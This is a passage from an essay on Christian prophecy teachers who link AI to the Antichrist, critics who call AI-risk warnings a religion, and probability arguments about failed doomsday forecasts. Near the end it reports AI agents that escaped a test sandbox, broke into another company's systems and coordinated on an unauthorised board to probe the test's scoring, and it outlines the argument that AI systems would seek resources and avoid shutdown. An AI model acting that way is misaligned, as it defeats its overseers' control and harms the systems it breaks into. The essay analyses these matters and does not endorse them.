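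Lennox wants to take John's scenario "much more seriously than Tegmark's" because people at every stage of history have set up images and bowed down to them. This is a good reason to expect idolatry in the future, but it doesn't support the idea that John foresaw a particular technology. Lennox does have a fair point against secular readers who discuss Tegmark's story with interest and laugh at Lennox's, because both describe a power that nobody can escape. But the grounds for believing them differ. Tegmark presented his story as one possibility among several and described the steps, so a reader who finds a step implausible can reject the story. Anyone who accepts Revelation as prophecy has a further reason to expect its scenario, but only other believers share that reason.

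### Four claims about AI in the end times

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, pastors with far larger audiences took up the subject. Most of them expect AI to be a tool of the Antichrist. Greg Laurie, for example, who leads a megachurch in California, says in *Is AI the Antichrist?* (Laurie, 2026) that it is not. He expects a literal man who will become a world figure and begin the great tribulation, though he thinks it "very possible" that AI will be part of the end-times scenario. The summary of his podcast episode, LifeAudio's *The Antichrist, Artificial Intelligence, and Living in a World of Cheap Imitations*, describes this man as charismatic and "peace-promoting", much like Solovyov's emperor.

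Jimmy Evans, a Texas pastor who founded the website EndTimes.com, goes further. DeSoto reports in *Artificial Intelligence, the Antichrist and the End Times*, written for the conservative Western Journal, that Evans told a Christian television programme that when AI came on the market in 2023 he had said, "It's announcing the arrival of the Antichrist." Laurie sees AI as a possible means, while Evans also sees it as a sign, which implies something about the date. Companies had been selling AI for decades by 2023, for example to detect card fraud and translate documents, but the public noticed it around then.

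Other teachers give more detail about what the tool would do. In *Are the End Times Near?* (Hallowell, 2023), Jeff Kinley, who has written more than thirty books, said a global regime would want to track both people and their transactions. He also worried that people would trust AI over anyone regarded as a conspiracy theorist. He was cautious about how prophecy and technology would fit together.

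A September 2026 BBC report also covers Mike Signorelli, who regards AI as integral to how the Antichrist arrives, and Philip Anthony Mitchell, who predicted more than a year earlier that AI would play a large role in the end times. Correio Braziliense in Brazil and Cumhuriyet in Turkey carried the report in Portuguese and Turkish. About 6,000 people attend Mitchell's Atlanta church each week and millions follow him online, according to *Why Atlanta pastor Philip Anthony Mitchell rejects the 'Black church' label* (Parker, Lovely and colleagues, 2026). All the pastors in the BBC report accept that AI can also do good.

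A second claim is that AI will animate the speaking image. Richard Schmidt, who runs a prophecy ministry in Wisconsin, makes the most detailed case in *Artificial Intelligence, Transhumanism, and the De-Evolution of Democracy*. He still reads both the Antichrist and the false prophet (his name for the beast from the earth) as human beings. He writes that earlier scholars could explain the image only as a supernatural act of Satan, but that AI now offers a feasible method. He cites the commentator David Levy, who reports that interpreters disagree on whether the image will be alive or only seem so, like "a computerized figure".

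Schmidt then ranks AI on ten levels, from simple rules to godlike power, and says that the fifth, self-awareness, makes the events of Revelation 13 possible. He took the levels from a YouTube video, and AI researchers do not use them. Self-awareness is also the wrong threshold, because the image has to speak, and chatbots could already converse in 2023 without anyone having shown that they were self-aware. Schmidt is inconsistent in his confidence, since he sees "little doubt" that AI will play a major role in the Antichrist's government but leaves open whether the false prophet will use it to bring the image to life.

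On a third reading, AI is itself the beast from the earth. The BBC report attributes this view to some unnamed Christians. Think About It's *Joe Rogan's AI Warning Just Got More Real*, a video on a fringe platform, considers whether "algorithmic systems rather than human actors" could perform the signs in the chapter. The English writer Paul Kingsnorth, a critic of modern technology, said something similar to a much larger audience when he told a New York Times podcast that technological progress would lead to beings that are "very Antichrist-like". The New York Times' *Could AI be the next Jesus?* explains this as a reference to a false prophet who imitates the Second Coming. The beast from the earth resembles a persuasive AI that speaks for a more powerful owner, but it also orders people to make the image. A reader who identifies AI with both the beast and the image therefore has to suppose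 two AI systems or merge two characters that John keeps separate.

The boldest claim, that AI is the Antichrist, has few well-known defenders, and the BBC report again attributes it only to "some". Stephen Driscoll, an Australian pastor who wrote *Made in Our Image*, comes closest. He told the BBC that he did not know who or what the Antichrist was, but that AI was a plausible candidate. The comedian and podcaster Joe Rogan wondered aloud whether Jesus could return as an AI. "It reads your mind, and it loves you," he said. To a Christian who expects a counterfeit Christ, Rogan's description would sound like the Antichrist's deception.

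Laurie thinks people can make AI into an antichrist in a weaker sense. The Greek prefix *anti* can mean "instead of" as well as "against", so he calls it "antichrist behavior" to seek wisdom, guidance and companionship from AI in place of God. This fits the letters of John, where there are many antichrists, but the label would apply to almost anything people rely on too much. Laurie uses AI himself and objects to dependence on it.

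Some writers leave it unclear whether the Antichrist will be a person using computers or a computer. *The Anti-Christ in the Digital Age*, an article by the Christian broadcaster Crawford Media Group, describes a "Digital Anti-Christ" who promises safety from catastrophe and uses deepfakes and algorithms to create one world with one belief. Despite this warning, the article insists that America must lead the development of AI, because Chinese leadership would be disastrous for Christianity.

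### Revelation 13 verse by verse

The healed wound in verse 3 is the detail of the chapter that is hardest to explain with AI. It belongs to the beast from the sea, and verse 14 attributes it to a sword. A ruler could fake his own death and recovery on video, but this reading still requires a ruler and many credulous witnesses. An interpreter who thinks the Beast is an AI could compare the wound to engineers shutting down a system and restoring it from a backup. Nothing in the chapter suggests this, and it leaves the sword unexplained.

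John next describes the whole world worshipping the Beast, which in this chapter means publicly submitting to a ruler who holds power over every nation. People already confide in chatbots, and a few have talked of them as gods, but neither is worship in this sense. AI could plausibly help a government increase real devotion to its leader by producing flattering propaganda for each citizen in their own language. Universal worship, however, would require one leader to control or win over every country and every existing religion, and AI companies and the governments behind them are currently rivals.

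In verse 13 the earth beast brings fire down from heaven in full view of the people. Schmidt quotes the commentator Grant Osborne, who reads this as a publicity stunt that copies the prophet Elijah. AI could fake a film of such an event, but armies have been able to drop fire from the sky without AI for over a century.

The speaking image in verses 14 and 15 is the best match. An AI system trained on a leader's speeches could answer questions in his voice through a statue, a robot or a telephone, and millions of people could talk to it at once. Before computers, a literal reader had to suppose a miracle or a trick. Levy, whom Schmidt cites, notes that religious showmen of the first century used ventriloquism to win followers, so John's first readers could easily have imagined a talking statue.

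The image also causes the death of those who refuse to worship. Schmidt thinks AI would let the Antichrist know who was obeying him, anywhere in the world. This is the most serious part of the comparison, because tyrants have always needed informers, clerks and soldiers, and some of those people refuse. Software that reads messages and recognises faces reduces the need for informers, and armed drones could one day reduce the need for soldiers. But somebody would still have to control the software and weapons in every country at once, and the prophecy teachers get the idea of that world government from Daniel and Revelation, not from anything they know about AI.

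The control of trade in verses 16 and 17 hardly needs AI, since a list of approved buyers would be enough and banks have refused individual cards for decades. AI adds the ability to judge loyalty from behaviour. Schmidt points out that whoever holds detailed personal data could use it to restrict buying and selling or to freeze people's assets. Yet a state with good enough AI would need a mark only as a sign of allegiance, because it could identify people by their faces or phones. Brandon Biggs, a YouTuber who claims to have foreseen the 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life, does not address this problem. In IBTimes Australia's *YouTuber Who Claims He Predicted Trump Assassination Attempt Now Warns of AI*, he predicts that a demon behind AI will form the mark and that Musk's Starlink satellites, which provide internet access and do not mark people, will be the start of the "beast system".

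AI makes surveillance, persuasion and exclusion from trade easier. Any modern dictatorship would want those powers, so a reader can worry about them without relying on Revelation. AI does least to explain the wound, the worship of one man and the reign over every nation, which are the features that would point specifically to John's Beast.

### Objections from other Christians

Many Christians who share Laurie's belief in a future Antichrist reject the idea that he is a machine. The Dallas Express' *When AI promises salvation Christians should pay attention* argues that he is a person because the Bible calls him "he" and the "man of sin", and adds that AI has no soul or moral agency and cannot rebel against God. The wording is strong evidence for anyone who reads the passages literally, especially as John calls 666 the number of a man. The point about souls is weaker, since a machine could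 rule people without having one. Neither argument rules out AI as the Antichrist's tool, which the article presents as far more likely.

A Christian commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people discuss AI risk, objected for another reason. The post, *A website you can share with Christians to get them on board*, promoted a website meant to persuade Christians that hostile AI could be the Antichrist, so that they would support regulation. The commenter called the argument "a stretch", saying that anyone can already claim to be Jesus and that a bot making the claim is no more convincing. The commenter also thought that most evangelicals have "antibodies" against such arguments, because they have watched people in their own communities match Revelation to the news and then turn out to be involved in something like a cult.

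Christians who read Revelation as a letter about Rome make a more basic objection, that John wrote it for seven ancient churches that knew nothing about computers. In a Vox interview repeated in AlterNet's *The religious right's most disturbing Trump fantasy just keeps getting bigger*, the historian Matthew Sutton says that believers who look for current events in the Bible read it "like it's a secret code book", which he calls a very modern habit. Readers have also applied the visions in Daniel, from which John took his beasts, to new enemies ever since the book was written. Young reports in *Redating the Dead Sea Scrolls and the Book of Daniel* that radiocarbon dating and AI-assisted handwriting analysis place one manuscript of Daniel closer to the middle of the second century BC. That supports the mainstream view that the book's author was responding to a persecution under the Greek king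 Antiochus IV.

A futurist can answer that a prophecy may have a first fulfilment in antiquity and another at the end. That is coherent, but if John's images fit Nero's Rome well because he was writing about Rome, they would be expected to partly fit any harsh government. A partial fit with some later power would then no longer suggest that the end is near.

Some prophecy writers apply a stricter standard. Others often cite a verse at the end of Daniel, about people going here and there to increase knowledge, as a prediction of modern technology. American Faith & Freedom's *Beware of Artificial Intelligence in the Church* says the verse is unlikely to refer to AI, because the Hebrew verb describes a person actively searching, and focuses instead on the speaking image.

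The third objection concerns dates, since Jesus says in Matthew's Gospel that nobody knows the day or the hour, not even the angels. Rubinstein (2026), in *JD Vance embraces his inner Peter Thiel with Antichrist warning*, recalls the followers of William Miller, who calculated from Daniel that the world would end on 22 October 1844. In Christianity Today's *End Times* collection, Léo Lehmann writes about why the church "so often (erroneously) predicts our own demise". Prophecy teachers today rarely set a day, but many say that time is short.

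Dispensationalists have a particular difficulty with reading AI as a sign of the end times. Schmidt teaches that the rapture could happen at any moment, and that the Antichrist's government comes after it. If so, AI cannot be a condition for the rapture, and believers will be gone before anyone builds the image of the beast. Schmidt nevertheless treats technology as a signal that Satan is speeding up his preparations. He can hold both views if the signal means only that the preparations are nearly complete, but then preparations that looked nearly complete in 1975 could also continue for another fifty years.

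The last group of critics thinks the question matters less than people suppose. Denison Forum's *Is AI a tool for the Antichrist?*, from an evangelical ministry in Texas, argues that Christians should not be afraid, because either the present troubles will pass or Jesus will return soon. Driscoll has called AI a plausible Antichrist, but he told the BBC that trying to predict the future from the Bible is not especially helpful. He prefers the example of Daniel, who lived in exile under several empires, could not stop any of them, and still lived well.

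### Scott Alexander's Antichrist

At a forecasting conference in Berkeley in 2025, the blogger Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who takes AI risk seriously, gave a satirical talk identifying the Beast as Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Every step of the argument imitates a move that serious interpreters make. He published the talk on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, as *My Antichrist Lecture* (2025) that October, when lectures on the Antichrist had become fashionable in Silicon Valley.

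Alexander begins with the speaking image, which he takes to be a large language model, and concludes that the Beast must be an AI company. He reads its seven heads as co-founders, having found no company with seven chief executives or presidents. By his count, OpenAI had eleven co-founders, DeepMind three, xAI five and Anthropic seven. He reads the ten horns as a "decacorn", investors' slang for a private company worth over $10 billion, and Anthropic is the only AI company on the list he found.

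The heads bear blasphemous names, and Alexander finds one for each co-founder. "Dario" means lord, and "Amodei" sounds like the demon Asmodeus. Alexander makes up a Proto-Sumerian root that the two names might share. Ben Mann is "Son of Man", a title of Christ. Alexander derives "dark twin" from Tom Brown's name using Greek and Old English. He puts the chance that a random person has a blasphemous name at 1%, so the chance that all seven do is one in a hundred trillion.

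He translates the verse about 666 as an instruction to take the Beast's headcount. Elsewhere in the New Testament, he points out, the Greek word for "number" in such phrases means the size of a group, as with the number of the twelve apostles. He renders *anthropou* ("of a man") as "Anthropic" and ends by looking at the company's staff numbers on LinkedIn. He interprets the mark as biometric proof that a user is human, taken from the palm or from creases in the forehead, which researchers had recently proposed as a substitute for fingerprints.

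He then identifies the woman clothed with the sun as Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, who wears yellow suits and stands in front of a flag with twelve stars. In his reading, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company Safe Superintelligence, is the prophet Elijah, since Ilya is the Russian form of the name. He identifies the investor Marc Andreessen as the Antichrist because "Anderson" means son of man and his firm's nickname, a16z, runs from A to Z like Christ's title "the Alpha and Omega".

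Each match depends on a choice that Alexander made after seeing the answer. He changed what counted as a head until he got seven. The ten horns also fit OpenAI and xAI, which were worth far more than $10 billion by then. Any company that grows large enough will pass through a headcount of 666. He links Samuel McCandlish of Anthropic to a demon called Samael, but says he could find nothing blasphemous in the names of OpenAI's founders, one of whom is Samuel Altman. His calculation about the names fails for the same reason as the other matches. He found blasphemy in all seven names, which suggests that the chance of finding it when looking for it is nearer to 100% than to 1%.

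### The odds of a match

Suppose an interpreter can choose the meanings of ten symbols after picking a powerful company or ruler to match them to, and has a 90% chance of finding some match for each symbol. If the matches are independent, the chance that all ten will fit by luck is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the interpreter instead had to write down one meaning for each symbol beforehand, and each had a 10% chance of fitting, the chance would be 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

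These two cases differ only in the number of meanings allowed. If each meaning has a 10% chance of fitting, an interpreter who can choose among 22 unrelated meanings has a 90% chance that at least one will fit (1 − 0.9²²). Finding that many is easy, since a head could be a founder, a director, a data centre, a product, a country or a hill, and "seven" could be a count, a date or a ranking.

| What the interpreter may choose | Chance for each symbol | Chance that all ten fit by luck |
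|---|---|---|
| One meaning, written down in advance | 10% | 1 in 10 billion |
| The best of 7 meanings | 52% | About 1 in 670 |
| The best of 22 meanings | 90% | 35% |
| The best of 22 meanings, for any of 10 candidates | 90% | About 99% for at least one candidate |

Interpreters also leave things out. If they may ignore up to two symbols that don't fit, the 35% rises to 93%.

A complete match is therefore weak evidence, even when it looks astonishing. Suppose all ten symbols would certainly fit if the interpretation were true. With 22 meanings to choose from, they would also fit 35% of the time if it were false, so the match is only about three times as likely if the interpretation is true. Someone who had given the interpretation a 1 in 1,000 chance should raise that to about 1 in 350. If the interpreter could also choose among ten candidates, the match should barely change that estimate.

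The percentages are invented, and real symbols are not independent. The comparison is still useful for judging serious interpreters by how much they specified in advance. The speaking image does better than most by this standard, because Levy was already comparing it to a computerised figure in his commentary. But people have long expected talking machines, so their arrival was never a one-in-ten surprise. Earlier teachers who did make specific predictions, such as a European confederacy of exactly ten nations, were wrong.

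### How many people believe it, and what they do about it

The Pew Research Center surveyed more than 10,000 American adults in April 2022 and found that 39% think "we are living in the end times", while 58% do not, according to Christianity Today's *Forty Percent Say We're in The End Times*. Among Christians, 47% agreed, though the share varied widely between churches.

| Group | Think we are living in the end times |
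|---|---|
| Historically Black Protestant churches | 76% |
| Evangelical Protestants | 63% |
| All Protestants | 55% |
| Catholics | 27% |
| Members of non-Christian religions | 29% |

The survey came seven months before ChatGPT's release, and these answers were not about AI. Respondents could also say yes without expecting anything soon, since many theologians hold that the "last days" began with Christ. The result still shows that prophecy teachers have a very large potential audience. Jonathan Cahn, one of the most popular, has written nine bestsellers since 2012 and has 1.2 million YouTube subscribers, according to WORLD's *Visions of the apocalypse*.

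Noreen Herzfeld, the theologian who contrasted cybernetic immortality with resurrection, told the BBC that talk of the end times flourishes during great change because it lets people feel that the stress around them is part of God's plan. She compared AI's effect on jobs to the Industrial Revolution and mentioned Silicon Valley warnings of a 10% or 15% chance that AI destroys everyone. Jeffrey Pugh, a professor at Elon University in North Carolina whose grandmother thought Franklin Roosevelt was the Antichrist, said that each age projects its fears onto the end-times story. For some Christians, the enemy was the Soviet Union during the Cold War and Islam after the attacks of September 2001.

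Those warnings may have changed the position of prophecy teachers. According to the Gospel Coalition, an American evangelical network, roles have reversed since the 1970s, when Lindsey was the one telling the public about the apocalypse and secular people could dismiss him as an eccentric. Now the people who build the technology predict one, often in biblical language. Joseph Hutchinson, a Baptist pastor in South Carolina, has noticed the effect on his congregation of about 150. In Mint's *AI has a god problem stretching from the Vatican to the Baptist Pulpit*, one of several reports on sermons about AI in the autumn of 2026, he says that the more people hear others project doom, the more they conclude that the preacher must have been right. The builders' warnings are evidence about AI, but they don't show that John was writing about it.

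The best evidence on how such beliefs affect behaviour comes from the psychologist Matthew Billet and three colleagues. They developed a questionnaire in six pilot studies with 2,079 people, then ran a main study with 1,409, after registering its design and predictions in advance. The participants were Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelicals, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. The work appeared in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* (Petrova 2026, *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans and predict responses to existential hazards*).

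The questionnaire separately measures how soon people expect the end, whether they think humans or divine forces will cause it, whether they believe they have a part to play, and whether they expect something good to follow. The researchers also asked about five kinds of global risk (economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal and technological). According to *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, published by the University of British Columbia, where two of the researchers work, people who thought the end was near and that humans were causing it saw more risk and supported more extreme action. People who thought divine forces were in control were less likely to support preventive measures.

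In an account from his own university, UC Irvine, Billet says that expecting the end soon predicted greater support for extreme action against current threats. This contradicts critics who have long suspected that people with such beliefs stop caring about the future, as the reviewer of Lindsey's film feared in 1978. Billet told the broadcaster DW that people who believe they have a role in the apocalypse, and that a utopia will follow, can tolerate threats that distress others.

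Pew's survey fits the less hopeful of these results. In it, 51% of people who thought we are living in the end times called climate change an extremely or very serious problem. Beliefnet reported that the figure was 62% among those who did not. Politics probably explains part of the gap, because white evangelicals are mostly Republicans and Republicans worry less about the climate.

It is hard to tell from these findings what Laurie's or Evans's followers would want governments to do about AI. They expect the end soon, which in Billet's data goes with support for drastic action, but they also believe that God controls the end, which goes with less support for prevention. In their story, humans build the AI and Satan uses it. The studies measured what people said they would support, not what they did, and a correlation cannot show that the beliefs caused the attitudes. The researchers asked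 about technological risk in general, so nobody has yet measured what happens when a congregation learns to see AI in Revelation 13.

Billet does give one example of a specific reading with practical effects, saying that beliefs about the mark of the Beast undermined mass vaccination against Covid-19. Something similar could happen with AI. As AI systems learn to pass for people online, some companies propose to give each person a code derived from an eye scan or a palm print, to prove that a person is behind an account. The designers may want to protect people from machines, but a believer who expects a compulsory mark on the body would have reason to refuse the code.

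## The charge that AI-risk warnings are a religion, 2023–2026

The pastors who find AI in Revelation 13 know they are making a religious claim. The AI-risk community, the researchers and advocates who hold that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of control, think their warnings rest on evidence and argument. Since 2023 several critics have replied that these warnings are an end-times belief without God. The critics agree on little else, and while some want governments to leave AI companies alone, others want much stricter rules for them.

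### The accusers

In June 2023, Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI, wrote in "Why AI Will Save the World" that AI risk had turned into a cult with the hallmarks of a millenarian movement, one that expects a sudden catastrophe to sweep away the present world. A week earlier, hundreds of researchers and executives had signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Andreessen also argued that AI is not alive and so has no more wish to kill people than a toaster has, and that the people who fear it could not say what observation would prove them wrong.

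Andreessen also sorted the campaigners into "Baptists" and "bootleggers", after two groups that gained from America's ban on alcohol. The Baptists thought drink was evil, and the bootleggers sold it illegally. He compared the bootleggers to executives who hope regulation will protect them from new competitors. His own firm stands to make money if AI companies face few rules. His "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published in October 2023, reads much like a creed. Many of its sentences begin with "We believe", and he calls AI a philosopher's stone.

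Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on racial and gender bias in AI, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who once belonged to one of the movements the two now criticise, attacked from the other side. Their paper "The TESCREAL Bundle", published in the journal *First Monday* in 2024, takes its title from an acronym for seven movements.

| Letters | Movement | Main idea |
|---|---|---|
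| T | Transhumanism | Use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing |
| E | Extropianism | A libertarian form of transhumanism, strongest in 1990s California |
| S | Singularitarianism | Machines will soon surpass people, and people should steer the event |
| C | Cosmism (its modern form) | People will merge with machines and spread through space |
| R | Rationalism | The online community around Eliezer Yudkowsky, which studies clear reasoning and worries about AI |
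| EA | Effective altruism | Use evidence to find the ways of doing the most good |
| L | Longtermism | Protecting the far future is a leading moral priority |

Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, donors and ideas, and that they descend from twentieth-century eugenics, whose supporters wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. The link is transhumanism, a word popularised in 1957 by the biologist Julian Huxley, a leading British eugenicist. Gebru and Torres put people who expect paradise from AGI in the same bundle as people who expect annihilation, and they use the bundle to explain why companies race to build AGI although nobody has shown that they should. James Hughes, the transhumanist who had told risk researchers that he wanted a world government, criticised the acronym with Eli Sennesh in 2023, when Torres was already promoting it. They thought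 it encouraged conspiracy thinking.

Gebru and Torres also make an argument that does not depend on the history. Engineers test a bridge or a medicine against a stated purpose, but a system meant to do everything has none, so nobody can properly test whether it is safe. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead. Many people in the AI-risk community could agree with this, because a powerful system that nobody can test is close to what they fear.

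Ruby Thelot's essay *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), written for the Social Science Research Council, makes the fullest comparison with religion. Thelot finds six stages in most millenarian stories and matches each to a stage in the story of AI. The right-hand column below applies the same stages to another warning, that gases in spray cans and refrigerators destroy the ozone layer.

| Stage | Thelot's version for AI | The ozone layer |
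|---|---|---|
| Soiled state | Bodies and minds are imperfect | Industry pollutes the air |
| Prophecy | AI will free people from their bodies | In 1974 two chemists warn that the gases destroy ozone |
| Tribulation | People lose jobs and society is in turmoil | A hole opens over Antarctica; skin cancer threatens to spread |
| Existential risk | A superintelligence with the wrong goals ends humanity | Ultraviolet light endangers crops and sea life |
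| Intervention | AI researchers work out how to give it the right goals | Governments agree in 1987 to phase out the gases |
| Utopia | Abundance, and minds that live in computers for ever | The ozone layer slowly recovers |

The chemists were right about the ozone layer. Most warnings of a serious danger that people could avert will pass through these stages, so doing so is little evidence of whether a warning is true. The last row fits the ozone layer worst and AI best. The closest likeness to Revelation is the hope of living forever in a computer.

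Thelot concludes from the similarity that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties". But the AI column combines two groups. Its prophecy and utopia come mainly from optimists such as Kurzweil, and its existential risk from people who fear what the optimists are building. Some people, including Bostrom, share both the hope and the fear, but even they see extinction and a good future as alternatives, and don't believe that the cataclysm is, in Thelot's words, "necessary for the arrival of paradise".

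*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) looks at investment in AGI rather than myths about it. It argues that ordinary hype collapses when a product disappoints, whereas "deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time, so nobody can check the promise and investors keep paying. The concept comes from an analysis of statements by AI leaders, which identifies nine kinds of uncertainty, including what AGI is, when it will arrive, how it will make money and whether it will kill everyone. Belsunces Gonçalves describes the result as a shared belief "not unlike faith", and fears of extinction as "wishful worries" that overshadow present problems and let the owners of AI pose as guardians of humanity. On this account, Andreessen is one of the believers, since he has written that letting people die by slowing AI down is "a form of murder".

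This theory explains well why companies have had little reason to define AGI. However, it depends on the premise that AGI is not technically feasible, for which the paper cites sceptical researchers while acknowledging that others disagree. Some of the paper's examples also fit the theory badly. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, said in 2011 that there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, a prediction that anyone can check in two years.

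### Ancestry, conduct and truth

Critics often move between three claims that each need different evidence: that the warnings have religious origins, that the people who issue them behave like a sect, and that the warnings are false.

To show that one idea descends from another, a historian needs evidence from texts and biographies of who read whom. Geraci did this for Moravec's and Kurzweil's hopes of immortality, but the evidence on where fears of extinction came from is thinner. Even proven descent doesn't make a belief false, and it counts against the belief only when the belief has no other support. Julian Huxley, a eugenicist, also helped to found the World Wildlife Fund, and his eugenics is no reason to doubt that tigers are endangered.

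Sociologists could test the claim that the community is a sect by comparing it with other groups and asking whether members defer to a leader, punish doubt or cut themselves off from outsiders. There is some evidence for it. Many effective altruists pledge a tenth of their income, and many rationalists in Berkeley live in shared houses and have read the same very long series of essays by Yudkowsky. Members of the Zizians, a small breakaway group hostile to the community's main organisations, have been charged over several killings since 2022. But the community also argues in public, and in 2022 effective altruists offered prizes for the best criticism of their own ideas. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work that underlies modern AI, came to his fears late and from outside the community, and left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about them.

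A group that behaves like a sect can still be right. The Quakers dressed alike and expelled members who married outsiders, and they were among the first Christians to campaign against slavery. Sect-like conduct matters mainly to people who cannot judge the arguments and have to rely on someone's word, because agreement among ten people who persuaded each other is weaker evidence than agreement among ten who reached the same view separately. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), by a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, lists groupthink among the things that distort the debate about AI, along with financial interests, which affect optimists as well. The bootlegger theory, that the warnings serve financial interests, fits some cases poorly, such as that of Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 to warn of extinction. His resignation is evidence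 that he is sincere, but not that he is right, since martyrs for false beliefs have been sincere too.

Only evidence about AI can show that the warnings are false. It would have to show that AI systems will not pursue goals of their own, that people will be able to control them, or that they will stay too weak to do great harm.

### Two hundred failed doomsdays

One argument is that people have been predicting the end of the world for two thousand years, and it is still here. Thelot points to a Wikipedia list of more than 200 dated predictions. *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), an essay in the political magazine Palladium, places AI last in a line of secular fears about industry, after nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming.

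The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule in the eighteenth century that puts a number on this. Suppose that something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, and that before the first trial every rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely. The chance that it happens on the next trial is then

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

With no correct prediction in 200, the answer is 1 in 202, or about 0.5%. Even if the chance that AI kills all 8.3 billion people alive were only 1 in 202, the expected number of deaths would be about 41 million, roughly the population of Canada.

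The figure also depends on what counts as a trial, which statisticians call the choice of reference class.

| Reference class | Record so far | Laplace's rule for the next case |
|---|---|---|
| Dated predictions of the end of the world | 0 of 200 came true | 0.5% |
| The same predictions, if each ten share one source and count once | 0 of 20 came true | 4.5% |
| Centuries in which *Homo sapiens* might have died out | 0 of about 3,000 | 0.03% |
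| Other human species that met *Homo sapiens* | 4 of 4 died out | 83% |
| Superintelligent machines | No cases | 50% |

The second row is included because the predictions are not independent. Preachers copy each other's arithmetic, and some name a new date when the old one passes. The fourth row counts the Neanderthals, the Denisovans and the small humans of Flores in Indonesia and Luzon in the Philippines. Scientists still argue about why they died out, and *Homo sapiens*, unlike AI, was not built to be useful to another species. The rule breaks down in the last row, where there are no cases and it returns the 50% chance it started from.

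None of these rows is obviously the right reference class. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected reference classes for this purpose. He said that people often find them unintuitive, although on some accounts they are the best place to start a forecast, and he accepted that superhuman AGI is in a real sense unprecedented. The choice should depend on how the predictions were made, because a bad record counts most against forecasts made by the same method. Most of the religious predictions were calculated from scripture.

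Palladium's list comes closer to AI, but the fears on it did not all turn out the same way. Famines on the scale that some writers predicted in the 1960s did not happen, partly because plant breeders raised harvests. Nuclear war could still happen, and the world is still warming. A warning that leads people to prevent a disaster is later counted as a false alarm.

Someone can also accept the base rate of 1 in 202 and still end up worried, because it is only a starting point. Raising the estimate from 0.5% to 10% takes evidence about 22 times as likely to turn up if the danger is real as if it is not, and whether such evidence exists is again a question about AI.

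### What survivors can observe

Every forecast of human extinction that anyone can look back on has failed, whether the danger was tiny or enormous, because nobody would have survived a correct one. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that this hides part of the record. In their view, people who estimate the danger from asteroids or supervolcanoes by counting past disasters will systematically underestimate the kinds that leave no observers.

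Most religious prophets cannot use this excuse. William Miller's followers expected to see Christ return in October 1844, and a resurrection and last judgment would have had billions of witnesses. People would have seen those predictions come true, so their failure counts fully against them.

Whether the anthropic shadow exists is disputed, and an imaginary example shows why. Suppose 1,000 planets have people on them. Half are safe, and each of the others has an even chance of losing everybody in the next million years. Afterwards, 500 safe planets and about 250 dangerous ones still have people, none of whom has seen an extinction. The share of dangerous planets among the survivors has fallen from a half to a third, so a clean record is some evidence of safety. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024), a working paper from a research institute at Oxford, likewise argues that unobservable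 catastrophes do not bias estimates from the historical record. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an online essay, also argues that the simple estimate is probably fine, but notes "a high chance that I am missing something".

A believer in the shadow could answer that survivors would find a clean record on either kind of planet, so the record is no evidence of which kind they live on, and the chance stays at a half. On that view, the past is no reason for either reassurance or alarm. The dispute changes little for AI, because no past century contained a superintelligent machine that people could have survived.

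### Forecast and prophecy

Jimmy Evans announced the coming of the Antichrist on the authority of scripture. A forecaster has to offer something that a person without faith can examine. This usually means giving a mechanism, a probability, and predictions that others can check before the catastrophe, and being willing to revise the forecast. The AI-risk community has a mixed record by this standard.

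The case for AI risk does best on the mechanism, which is usually argued in four steps. First, companies are building AI systems that pursue goals. Second, training does not reliably give a system the goals its makers intended. Third, almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off, so systems with very different goals would tend to seek resources and avoid shutdown (researchers call this instrumental convergence). Fourth, a system much more capable than people could win a conflict with them. Critics can dispute each step separately. Andreessen disputes the first when he compares AI to a toaster. Robin Hanson disputes the last because he expects no single project to get far ahead of its rivals.

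Events have since weakened the toaster comparison. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped the environment meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that hundreds of agents had taken part, coordinating on an unauthorised message board. It judged that they were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring software worked. Whether or not a machine can want anything, these agents pursued a goal by means their makers did not intend, much as predicted in the second and third steps.

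The incident is only weak evidence about the fourth step. The agents did not try to kill anyone or take over anything beyond the computers they attacked, and OpenAI contained them. A sceptic who expects AI to cause serious security breaches and nothing worse could also have predicted it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such an incident had a 60% chance of happening by now if the warnings of extinction are right and 30% if they are wrong. Someone who had given the warnings a 5% chance of being right should then raise that to about 9.5%.

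The probabilities are the weakest part of the case. According to Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, Yudkowsky puts the chance of doom at roughly 95–100%, Hinton at 10–20% and Andreessen at 0%. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median estimate for human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power was 5%, although only about one in seven of those invited took part. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median was 0.38% among superforecasters, people with outstanding records on short-range questions. The two groups debated for months, but their estimates barely converged.

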